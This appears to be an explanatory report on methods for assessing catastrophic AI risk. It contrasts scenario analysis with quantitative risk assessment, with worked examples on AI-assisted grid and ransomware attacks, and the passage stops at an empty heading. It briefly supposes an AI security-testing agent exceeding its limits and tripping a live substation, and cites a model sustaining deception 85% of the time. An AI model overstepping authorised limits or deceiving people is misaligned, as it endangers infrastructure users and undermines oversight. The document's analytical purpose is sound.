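# Exploratory scenario analysis and full risk assessment for catastrophic AI risks

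## What a risk assessment and a scenario analysis each set out to do

Governments and AI companies study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence in two main ways. In a full risk assessment, analysts define a hazard, estimate its likelihood and consequences, state how confident they are in those estimates, and compare the result with other risks or with a limit. In an exploratory scenario analysis, analysts map several possible futures and the routes to them, without estimating likelihoods, to find out what could happen and what to prepare for. People use the phrase "risk assessment" loosely for both, but only a full risk assessment gives grounds for calling one danger bigger than another.

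An attack on a power grid by people using AI illustrates the difference. Elements of such an attack have already occurred. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes coordinated attacks on 30 Polish renewable energy sites and a large heat and power plant, which shows that energy companies are a target whatever tools attackers use. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, describes hackers who used commercial AI models to plan and carry out an attack on Monterrey's water company. The hackers got into its office systems and tried to reach the systems that run the equipment. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure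 sectors since at least October. Damage to utilities was modest as of August, when Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) described boil-water notices in some towns and an attack on a British power plant that didn't affect the country's wider supply.

One analyst might ask how likely a serious grid attack is, how bad it would be, and how it compares with an ice storm or a failed transformer. To answer, the analyst must first specify the grid, the period, and the size of outage that counts, then estimate how often people will try, how often they will succeed, and how much damage each successful attack would do. A utility could use the answer to decide whether to spend its next ten million dollars on network security or on cutting back trees.

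A second analyst might ask what forms the attack could take and how people would respond to each. Criminals might lock the operator's office computers for ransom, and the operator might then switch off the power itself because it can no longer see what its equipment is doing. A hostile state might sit inside the control systems for a year and wait for a cold week to attack. An AI agent doing authorised security testing might exceed its limits and trip a live substation. For each scenario, the analyst works out what would have had to go wrong first, who would restart the power stations, how long hospital generators would last, and whether engineers could still run substations by hand. This may well reveal that nobody has arranged fuel deliveries for the hospitals, though it won't reveal which scenario is most likely.

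### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, such as a storm, a badly maintained transformer or a piece of malicious software. A *threat* is an actor with both the intent and the capability to cause harm. The US Department of Homeland Security's glossary of risk terms (DHS, 2010) distinguishes the two by whether the harm is directed at a target, but it also lists cyberattacks as "intentional hazards" and allows natural events to count as threats. Using *hazard* as the broad term and *threat* only for actors avoids this inconsistency.

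A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat succeed, and the idea also applies to natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) distinguishes two ways New Orleans's flood defences failed during Hurricane Katrina. In some places the water rose above the height the levees were designed for. In others the levees collapsed before the water reached their design height, because the soil under them was weaker than the engineers had thought. This weakness in the soil existed before the storm, but no one had identified it.

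The *consequence* is the harm that follows if the event happens, measured in deaths, money or disruption. *Likelihood* is the chance that something happens, expressed either in words such as "unlikely" or as a number. Security agencies often calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. In that formula, threat means only the likelihood that someone attempts the attack, and vulnerability only the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. A *scenario* is a description of a sequence of events leading from a starting condition to an outcome. It is not a forecast, and it can be useful even if the events it describes will probably never happen.

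### Risk as a set of triplets

The standard definition of risk comes from two engineers who worked on nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone asking about a risk is really asking three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

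R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

A toy version for a single grid operator might look like this. The figures are invented, and the scenarios are mutually exclusive, as Kaplan and Garrick require.

| Scenario | Likelihood in one year | Consequence | Chance of this much damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders reach the office network, no power lost | 20% | $5 million | 22.1% |
| Regional outage lasting hours | 2% | $200 million | 2.1% |
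| Outage across several states lasting days | 0.1% | $10 billion | 0.1% |

The last column adds up the likelihoods, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, and they insist that the curve is the risk. Many people prefer to multiply each likelihood by its consequence and add the products, which here gives $1 million, $4 million and $10 million, or $15 million a year. This figure is useful, but it would be the same for an operator that lost exactly $15 million every year. Two thirds of it comes from an event that would happen about once in a thousand years. An operator that put aside $15 million annually would have far too much money in nearly every year and far too little in the year that event happened.

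In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick remove the likelihoods, leaving a set of pairs, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which they call the hazard, in a technical sense of the word. An exploratory scenario analysis produces something close to this. The analyst answers the first question at length and the third in part, since a scenario usually describes the kind of harm and its rough size without measuring every outcome on a common scale. The second question, about likelihood, is left unanswered. A full assessment requires the analyst to answer all three questions and state how far the answers can be trusted.

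Critics of an early study of reactor accidents objected that any such list is incomplete because the things that can go wrong are endless, and that the omitted scenarios are the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick agree that the list is incomplete and propose adding a row, "other", for every scenario nobody has thought of. Analysts can estimate the likelihood of that row from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Kaplan and Garrick add that the objection applies equally to whatever one would do instead of building the reactor.

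This answer works fairly well for reactors, because years of operation without a surprise are evidence about the next year. It works less well for AI, because a year without surprises from one generation of models is weak evidence about the next generation, which may have new capabilities. The "other" row is then large and hard to quantify. This is much of the case for exploratory work, which moves scenarios out of that row and into the named ones.

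### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether reaching in for his mail was risky, he would have said of course not. He would have been wrong because he lacked information, not because anything about the snake was random.

Specialists distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. One in three of the known faces has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, and as many as four might. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, Belief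 and the upper figure, 4/6, Plausibility, and argues that a single probability hides the gap between them.

That single probability depends partly on a guess about the hidden faces. The true long-run frequency of stars could be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. If the player assumes that each hidden face has a one in three chance of carrying a star, matching the proportion among the visible faces, the expected number of stars is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, and the estimate is 2/6, or 1/3. If the player assumes that each hidden face is as likely as not to carry one, the estimate rises to 2.5/6, about 42%. The two estimates use the same evidence and differ only because of the guess. Rolling the die a thousand times would gradually show how accurate the guess was, and turning it over would show this at once, but the next roll would still be random.

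Researchers disagree about whether probability is adequate when little is known. Kaplan and Garrick thought it was. They advised analysts to treat the frequency of an event as unknown and draw a probability curve over its possible values, and they held that where data are short "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." Sixteen years later, in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) still did not see the deficiency in traditional ideas that newer theories were meant to repair. Lohn thinks probability suits some problems but not others. Break-ins to computer networks are common enough for statistics, and analysts can trace the steps that lead to them. A catastrophe caused by AI has no such record. In one of Lohn's examples, researchers may measure that a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time and still not know when a model would begin to deceive anyone or how society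 would respond.

Everyone agrees that a die has six faces, but people dispute even the possible outcomes of advanced AI. Under *deep uncertainty*, experts cannot agree on the model of how things work, on the probabilities, or on the value of the outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes disagreement about the model. Some people think today's AI is overhyped, others think it is a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and others think it is the forerunner of systems that may escape human control. People also disagree widely about the probabilities. Lohn cites one study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001, while a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25, which is 250 times as high.

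The grid attack involves both randomness and ignorance. Whether criminals pick this utility this year is largely random, and past intrusions help estimate how likely that is. The uncertainty about what attackers will be able to do with the models of 2028 comes mostly from ignorance.

### What counts as catastrophic

There is no agreed threshold for calling a risk "catastrophic". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of AI conduct. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts and used a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Other researchers are concerned only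 with human extinction. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people now alive, so even the survey's threshold is far below extinction.

Raising the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe changes the evidence an analyst can use. To judge whether an attack on the power grid could kill 50 people, the analyst can use records of past blackouts. For a million deaths, the analyst would have to describe how power could stay off long enough for water, food and medical supplies to fail across a large region, and would rely on models and judgment for most of the steps. A grid attack hardly seems capable of causing extinction on its own, and the analyst would first have to establish whether any route to extinction exists.

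The choice of units also matters. SB 53's two figures work out at $20 million for each person killed or hurt, and the survey's at $100,000 for each death. An event can therefore reach the survey's catastrophic level through financial losses long before it does through deaths, and two experts who give the same answer may be picturing different disasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have concentrated on one type of harm, that the anchors at a given level may not be equivalent, and that small changes in the anchors could push individual risks across the 10% mark used to compare results. The $10 billion outage in the table above would fall short of catastrophic in the survey, but could qualify under SB 53 if enough of the loss were property damage and the law covered the AI's role in it.

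### Where the two methods come from

Full risk assessment developed around nuclear reactors. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first mishap and follows each branch forward, according to which safety systems work. Analysts assign a probability to every step and combine the probabilities. Aerospace and chemical engineers took up the approach, and after the attacks of September 2001 the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to assess both terrorism and hurricanes under one broad definition of risk. Terrorism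 raises a difficulty that equipment failure does not, because terrorists choose their targets. DHS notes that barriers around one government building may send them to the building next door. AI raises the same difficulty and adds another, since the older methods assume that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless applies the approach to AI, with nine models that estimate the yearly economic damage from different types of AI-assisted cyberattack.

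Scenario analysis was first developed to study nuclear war, for which there were no statistics. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, the physicist Herman Kahn spent much of the 1950s describing how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, and what would be left. Around 1970 Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the technique into business. In one of their scenarios, oil-exporting countries restricted supply and prices jumped. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had at least thought about it beforehand. The planners had offered several futures and one of them fitted, so the episode is weaker evidence of successful prediction than people often suggest. A better argument for the method is that managers can test a plan against all of the futures and see where it fails. DHS lists this use as "alternative futures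 analysis", and the Federation of American Scientists applies the same reasoning to AI, recommending policies that would hold up whichever view of the technology proves right. Most work on catastrophic AI risk still only describes scenarios. Jackson and colleagues find few methods in it for attaching probabilities to them, which makes it hard to use for ranking safety measures or setting limits.

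## How a national security risk assessment is carried out

A government has to use the same procedure to assess an attack on the power grid, a flood and a pandemic if it wants to compare them. Its analysts first set a scope and a time horizon and define the event. They estimate threat, vulnerability and consequence, then combine the estimates. Finally, they say how confident they are, rank the risk against others, choose what to do about it, and repeat the assessment later.

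Several US bodies have published official versions of this procedure. DHS defines the terms in its 2010 glossary. NIST, the US standards agency, issued its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* for federal computer systems in 2012. It divides the work into preparing, conducting, communicating and maintaining an assessment. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which works against foreign espionage, set out threat, vulnerability and consequence in *Supply Chain Risk Management* (2019), a short guide from its parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Supply Chain Risk Management* (2024) still lists all three for organisations to consider. The centre also published a Framework for Assessing Risk in 2021, which the Federation of American Scientists cites as a source for the usual formula.

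### Scope, time horizon and event

Analysts should begin with the decision that the assessment will support, although they don't always know what it is. When the National Research Council reviewed the US Department of Homeland Security, it found modellers studying the effects of an earthquake on the New Madrid Fault in the central United States. The leaders of the offices responsible could give no reason for commissioning the work other than to build new modelling capabilities.

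The scope of a risk assessment determines whose losses are counted. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, for example, estimates the physical damage that terrorists could do to its own facilities but leaves out wider social disruption, which is outside its mandate. The National Research Council thought this analysis might be good for the Port Authority's managers but inadequate for judging the real risk of an attack. Similarly, a grid operator that counts only repairs and lost sales will estimate a much smaller loss from a blackout than a government that also counts harm to patients in hospitals without power.

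The time horizon affects what evidence is useful. When assessing risks over the next few months, analysts can use intelligence about what particular enemies intend. They know almost nothing about what enemies will intend over the life of equipment that will last thirty years. For that longer period, the National Research Council recommends planning for the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of disruption.

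Assessors then need to define the event precisely enough that two people looking back would agree on whether it had happened. "A cyberattack on the grid" is too broad, since it covers both a stolen password and a national blackout. A workable definition might be a cyberattack that cuts power to at least half a million of the operator's customers for at least four hours within the next twelve months. The choice of definition can change the result. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the 2023 edition of the UK's national register of risks rated the impact of cyberattacks on infrastructure as "moderate" when it grouped them together, but rated the impact of an attack that brought down the whole electricity transmission system as "catastrophic."

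### Estimating the three factors

To estimate threat, analysts have to judge both intent and capability. A group is unlikely to try to damage a substation if it lacks either the desire or the skill. ODNI tells analysts to look for specific and credible evidence that an adversary might target the item they are assessing.

Analysts can estimate the likelihood of a flood by counting past floods, but for attacks they usually have to ask experts. In an example from DHS, analysts use what they know of terrorists' strategies and past operations to estimate a 10% chance of an attack within five years. The National Research Council reviewed how DHS obtained such judgments and found that the choice of experts depended largely on who was available. It wanted DHS to record the assumptions behind each estimate and any dissenting views, and to track how often the experts were right.

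In assessing vulnerability, ODNI distinguishes weaknesses that come from poor design or quality control from those that someone has planted. In one of its examples, a maintenance technician roams a facility unsupervised and replaces a broken circuit board with a counterfeit containing malware. Planted weaknesses complicate the analysis because an attacker has already acted, so the estimate of vulnerability includes part of the estimate of threat.

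Direct damage is the easiest consequence to measure, but it is sometimes a small part of the total. The National Research Council cites the 1998 ice storm in eastern Canada, which had a moderate direct cost but catastrophic indirect effects, because it disrupted or shut down transport, electricity and water for weeks.

To add deaths and financial losses together, an analyst has to assign a monetary value to deaths. Governments often use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. In DHS's example, a measure that cuts the yearly risk of death by one in a million for 20 million people saves 20 lives a year, which is worth $100 million at $5 million a life. DHS warns that the figure is not meant for very large reductions in the risk of death, so it may not apply to preventing an AI catastrophe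 that could kill a large share of a population.

### The formula and its units

The usual way to combine the estimates is to multiply them:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The product is meaningful only if each factor has the right unit. The flood column below follows the National Research Council, and the grid figures are invented.

| Factor | Unit | River flood | Attack on the grid |
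|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Probability in a stated period | Chance that the river reaches a given flow | 40% chance of a serious attempt in a year |
| Vulnerability | Probability, given the event or attempt | Chance that the levee fails at the resulting water level | 5% chance that the attempt succeeds |
| Consequence | Dollars or deaths per event | Damage to buildings on the flood plain | $200 million |

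For the grid, the chance of a successful attack in the year is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. Multiplying this by $200 million gives an expected loss of $4 million a year. The toy table in the previous section lists the same figures for the regional outage, without splitting them into their parts.

An analyst who expects repeated attempts can replace the 40% with a number of attempts per year. Ten independent attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, would average half a success a year, for an expected annual loss of $100 million. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 40%, not 50%, because more than one attempt would succeed in some years. People who confuse the two measures of threat can make a large mistake without noticing.

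The official versions differ in how far they support multiplying the factors. DHS defines threat and vulnerability as likelihoods, so its factors can be multiplied. NIST treats risk as typically a function of the likelihood and size of harm, with threats and vulnerabilities affecting the likelihood. It lets each organisation choose between numbers, words and scores. ODNI describes risk as arising when an adversary's capabilities and intentions line up with a weakness in the system, and gives no rule for calculating it.

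Many organisations rate each factor from 1 to 5 instead. DHS calls this a semi-quantitative method and cautions that its results have no meaning outside the method that produced them. For example, a score of 60 does not represent $60 million in losses, and a risk that scores 60 may not be twice as bad as one that scores 30.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a part of DHS, simplified the formula because it lacked staff and time. Congress told it to judge risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence when it gave out security grants, but FEMA could not study the vulnerability of every applicant, so it set vulnerability at 1.0 for everyone. For most grants it gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%, and consequence depended mainly on population. The National Research Council concluded that the formula came close to using population as a stand-in for risk, and told FEMA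 to say so.

### Confidence, ranking and treatment

The $4 million figure for the grid is less certain than it looks. If the chance that an attempt succeeds could be anywhere from 2% to 15%, the expected loss would range from $1.6 million to $12 million. Varying one input like this to see how much the result changes is called a sensitivity analysis. The National Research Council found that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten, or more, is not uncommon even in mature assessments of floods and industrial accidents.

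Some analysts obscure uncertainty by reporting results to more decimal places than the data support. DHS staff showed the council's committee an example, with made-up data, in which better security raised a protection score for part of downtown Chicago from 52.48 to 68.78. They described this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had decreased by 31.06%. It also pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, in which case security would have got worse.

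Analysts can rank risks only if they have assessed them in the same way. Suppose the same operator expects to lose $9 million a year to ice storms, with a range from $6 million to $13 million. Storms are probably the bigger risk, but the two ranges overlap, and an honest analyst would say so in the ranking.

DHS lists four ways to treat a risk. The operator can accept the risk, avoid it by disconnecting its control systems from outside networks, control it with better security, or transfer it by buying insurance. The risk that remains after treatment is the residual risk. DHS also distinguishes a decision based mainly on the assessment from one *informed* by it, where officials also weigh factors such as cost, law or politics.

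The biggest risk is not necessarily the best place to spend money. This is one of the objections in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Suppose the grid operator has $10 million to spend. Cutting back trees would reduce its storm losses by a tenth, saving $0.9 million a year. Network security would halve the success rate of attacks, saving $2 million a year, even though attacks are the smaller risk. To compare the options, the operator needs to estimate the risk with and without each treatment and see which reduces it more.

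NIST describes the validity of a risk assessment as "bounded in time" and recommends repeating the assessment throughout the life of a system. To make the repeats comparable, analysts have to record their risk model and the reason for each value. Other experts can then get the same result from the same data, and later teams can identify trends. Analysts may have to repeat AI assessments often, because an estimate of what attackers can do may be out of date once a stronger AI model is released.

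### The UK National Risk Register

The UK applies a version of this procedure to the whole country and publishes much of the result. The government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of its internal National Security Risk Assessment. The register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

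The officials responsible for each risk describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill. Every risk needs such a scenario because the government might otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to an internal description of the method released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

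Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Impact covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by combining three judgments into one percentage, which puts a terrorist plot on the same scale as a flood. The government then plots impact and likelihood on a five-by-five risk matrix. The unknown pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national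 power outage also scores 5 for impact, but its likelihood is low.

The matrix shows only one point on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, near the severe end, and doesn't show expected loss. This suits planners who need to know how many hospital beds or water tankers a bad year would require. It would be less useful to an insurer, because a hazard that does most of its damage through frequent small events can look minor.

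The government also assesses attacks and other malicious risks over two years, because they can change quickly, and everything else over five. If the yearly chance is constant, a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, while 5% over two years is about 2.5% a year. The government may therefore expect a cyberattack considerably more often than a flood with the same likelihood score.

### Where AI appears in the register

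The UK separates acute risks, which are sudden events needing an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks using a separate method, and AI as a whole does not appear on the matrix.

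UK officials must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to and worsen each acute risk. The UK government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to launch. The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register adds several entries that this could affect. In one, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, an attacker plants destructive malware in a water company's control systems. The company can no longer see or control its own equipment, people die, and recovery could take several months.

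This arrangement works reasonably well while AI mainly makes existing dangers worse, but less well for an event that only AI could cause. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government keeps all risks under review and noted that it treats AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A sudden loss of control would fit the government's definition of an acute risk, but officials would need grounds for a likelihood score before they could plot it.

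### When threat and vulnerability rise together

The National Research Council considered it sound to break a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. But it rejected multiplying the three to calculate the risk of terrorism, because they are usually not independent and because a change in one can lead people to change another. It did not raise this objection for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, for which it judged DHS's models close to the state of the art. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, raised a similar concern in 1976 when he warned that the study treated failures as basically random, an assumption that was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

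Cox makes the same complaint about dependence. An example with invented numbers shows how much dependence can matter. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the mild world, next year's AI models give attackers little help, so threat and vulnerability are both 0.2. In the severe world, the models help a great deal, so more people try, a larger share succeed, and both figures are 0.8. A successful attack causes a loss of 100 in either world.

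The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 in the mild world and 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 in the severe one. The worlds are equally likely, so the true expected loss is the average, 34. An analyst who first averages threat and vulnerability across the two worlds gets 0.5 for each, and so an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. This is more than a quarter too low, even though both averages are correct.

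The missing 9 comes from the tendency of the two factors to rise and fall together, which statisticians measure as covariance:

E[T × V] = E[T] × E[V] + Cov(T, V)

E means the average over the two worlds. Threat and vulnerability are each 0.3 below their average in the mild world and 0.3 above it in the severe one, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and multiplying by 100 gives 9. If they moved in opposite directions, with many attempts in the world where defences were strong, the true figure would be 16 and the shortcut would overstate the risk. If threat, vulnerability and consequences all rose together, with consequences of 50 in the mild world and 150 in the severe one, the expected loss would be 49, almost double the shortcut's 25.

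The National Research Council notes that analysts can in principle avoid this error by estimating each factor conditionally on the others before multiplying. Here, that means multiplying the factors within each world and then averaging the results across worlds. It is harder to identify the worlds and estimate how likely each one is. Experts who estimate threat and vulnerability in separate meetings will probably not supply that information unless asked.

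The Federation of American Scientists instead calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation. It uses the three factors to identify where a government could intervene, for example by keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers, repairing weak systems, or preparing for failure. This is a fair defence of the formula as a checklist, but not of multiplying the factors to rank one danger above another, and that ranking is the reason for doing a full risk assessment.

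### Adversaries who adapt

Conditional estimates don't solve the problem of feedback. An attacker, unlike a river, may well look for the weakest defense. DHS calls this response *threat shifting* and lists four forms: attackers may wait, choose another target, put in more resources, or change their method.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that someone will attack one of two substations, A or B, this year. An attack on A has a 60% chance of succeeding and causes $100 million in damage if it does. An attack on B has a 50% chance of succeeding and causes $80 million in damage if it does. The attacker knows these figures and picks the target with more expected damage per attempt. The defender can spend a fixed budget entirely on A or divide it between A and B.

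| Defender's choice | Expected damage per attempt at A | Expected damage per attempt at B | Attacker's target | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | $60 million | $40 million | A | $30 million |
| Everything on A | $20 million | $40 million | B | $20 million |
| Budget divided | $35 million | $32 million | A | $17.5 million |

An analyst who assumed that the attacker would stay at A would expect the first plan to cut the loss from $30 million to $10 million. But the attacker moves to B, and the loss is $20 million. Dividing the budget leads to a smaller loss than the first plan, even though the analyst's calculation favors the first plan.

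That result assumes the attacker can switch from A to B without any disadvantage, which DHS says is often but not always true. Attackers who have to change plans may lose time, spend more, expose themselves to the police or settle for a less damaging target. If having to start again at B lowered the chance of an attack from 50% to 40%, putting everything on A would reduce the loss to $16 million and again be the better plan. DHS adds that switching can also increase the risk, by pushing an attacker towards a method that is more likely to work or does more damage.

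The National Research Council recommended models that military planners had developed for this problem. The defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that reply does the least damage. In some versions, the defender also responds after the attack. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School had by then used network models in more than 100 studies of infrastructure such as power lines, water supplies and railways. The results are only as good as the assumptions about what attackers want and know, which may not fit, for example, a criminal who wants a quick ransom and never compares substations.

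Analysts who score sites one at a time can underestimate the danger from a coordinated attack, such as the one that hit 30 renewable energy sites in Poland in December 2025. If two substations back each other up, losing either might cost $1 million and losing both $500 million, so adding their separate scores would miss nearly all of the danger. A model of the whole network can start from the loss of both substations, whatever the cause, and work out who would be without power. The analyst then needs much less information about the attacker, but the model only estimates how well the system would cope, not how likely the attack is.

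### What a risk matrix loses

A risk matrix loses information when it replaces numbers with scores. On the UK scale, a 5% chance and a 24% chance both score 4. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a one in a thousand chance and a one in a million chance both score 1. The top impact score has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed everyone could score no higher than the pandemic does now. This hardly matters for most of the register's entries, but it matters a great deal for the AI risks that people call existential, because the dispute is often over these differences.

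A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose, as an invented addition to the UK scale, that an impact score of 4 covers losses from £1 billion to £10 billion. One risk has a 1.1% chance of costing £1.1 billion, and another has a 0.9% chance of costing £9 billion. Both score 4 for impact, but the first scores 3 for likelihood and the second scores 2. The matrix therefore ranks the first risk higher, even though its expected loss is about £12 million and the second's is £81 million, nearly seven times as much.

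Multiplying the scores makes the problem worse because raising a risk's likelihood score from 2 to 4 doubles the product, while the probability it represents rises about 25 times. The National Research Council cites simple examples by Cox in which such formulas produce nonsensical advice.

Defenders of the matrix can reply that the inputs are rarely good enough to justify anything finer than bands. If nobody can tell 0.9% from 1.1%, giving a minister both figures would be another case of false precision, while a band at least reflects the uncertainty. This is a reasonable argument for publishing bands, but analysts can still keep the underlying estimates and use them when two risks fall close to a boundary.

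The UK government also relies less on the exact order of the risks than the picture suggests. It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams to prepare for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether a power cut comes from a storm, a hacker or a voltage surge like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. Misjudging the likelihood of any of these by one band is unlikely to change the decision to buy the generator.

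## Applying the assessment to one hazard: AI-assisted cyberattack

Cyberattack is the easiest of the catastrophic AI hazards to assess with numbers. Police, insurers and security companies keep records of past attacks, specialists have catalogued the stages that attacks usually go through, and victims can often estimate their financial losses. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 experts, found no equivalent catalogue of stages for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control.

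The records are still poor. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers rarely publicise their failures, so analysts know more about successes than about attempts. Sources also disagree about how many victims pay when ransomware, a type of malicious software, locks their files and demands money. In the data Murray and colleagues gathered, one survey found that 56% of victims had paid and recovered their data, while two other sources put the share who pay at about 30%.

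AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. They give a model a set of hacking tasks and add safeguards if it does well enough. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scores on these tasks are only inputs to a risk estimate. No one can tell from a score of 60% how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack, or what the victims will lose.

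*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for getting from test scores to an expected yearly loss. Analysts choose scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate what each factor would be without AI. They then decide which test scores are relevant to which factors, ask experts how AI would change each factor, and combine the answers. The companion cyber study applied these steps to nine types of attack.

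### Scenarios and a baseline without AI

Analysts define each scenario by its attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs, with a few days and up to $1,000, to the most capable national cyber agencies. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, from which the researchers chose nine. They favoured common types of attack and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the nine can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

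Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the first two gives the frequency of attempts. The researchers estimate them separately because AI could draw new people into crime, let existing criminals work faster, or both.

To succeed, an attacker must pass every stage in a chain of at most 14. Experts estimate the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before, and the analyst multiplies these estimates to get the overall chance of success. Small changes compound quickly. An attack with eight stages would succeed about 5.8% of the time if the chance of passing each stage were 70%, and about 10% of the time if it were 75%. If experts were wrong by only five percentage points at every stage, the overall estimate could therefore be off by nearly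 three quarters.

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, Murray and colleagues arrived at these baseline figures:

| Factor | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups, each of about ten people | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $102 million |

The damage figure is the sum of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000 per victim, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 each.

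In the researchers' baseline, the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. To check this against other data, the researchers scaled it up to the roughly 3,000 people they believe do this kind of work. That gives $600 million, fairly close to one company's estimate of $813 million in worldwide ransom payments in 2024. The match is mildly reassuring about the total, but it is little evidence for the separate estimates behind it, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would have given the same total.

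They also tested whether expert review would catch mistakes by giving a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests the reviewer was paying attention, but they tested only one person, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest ones.

### Adding AI

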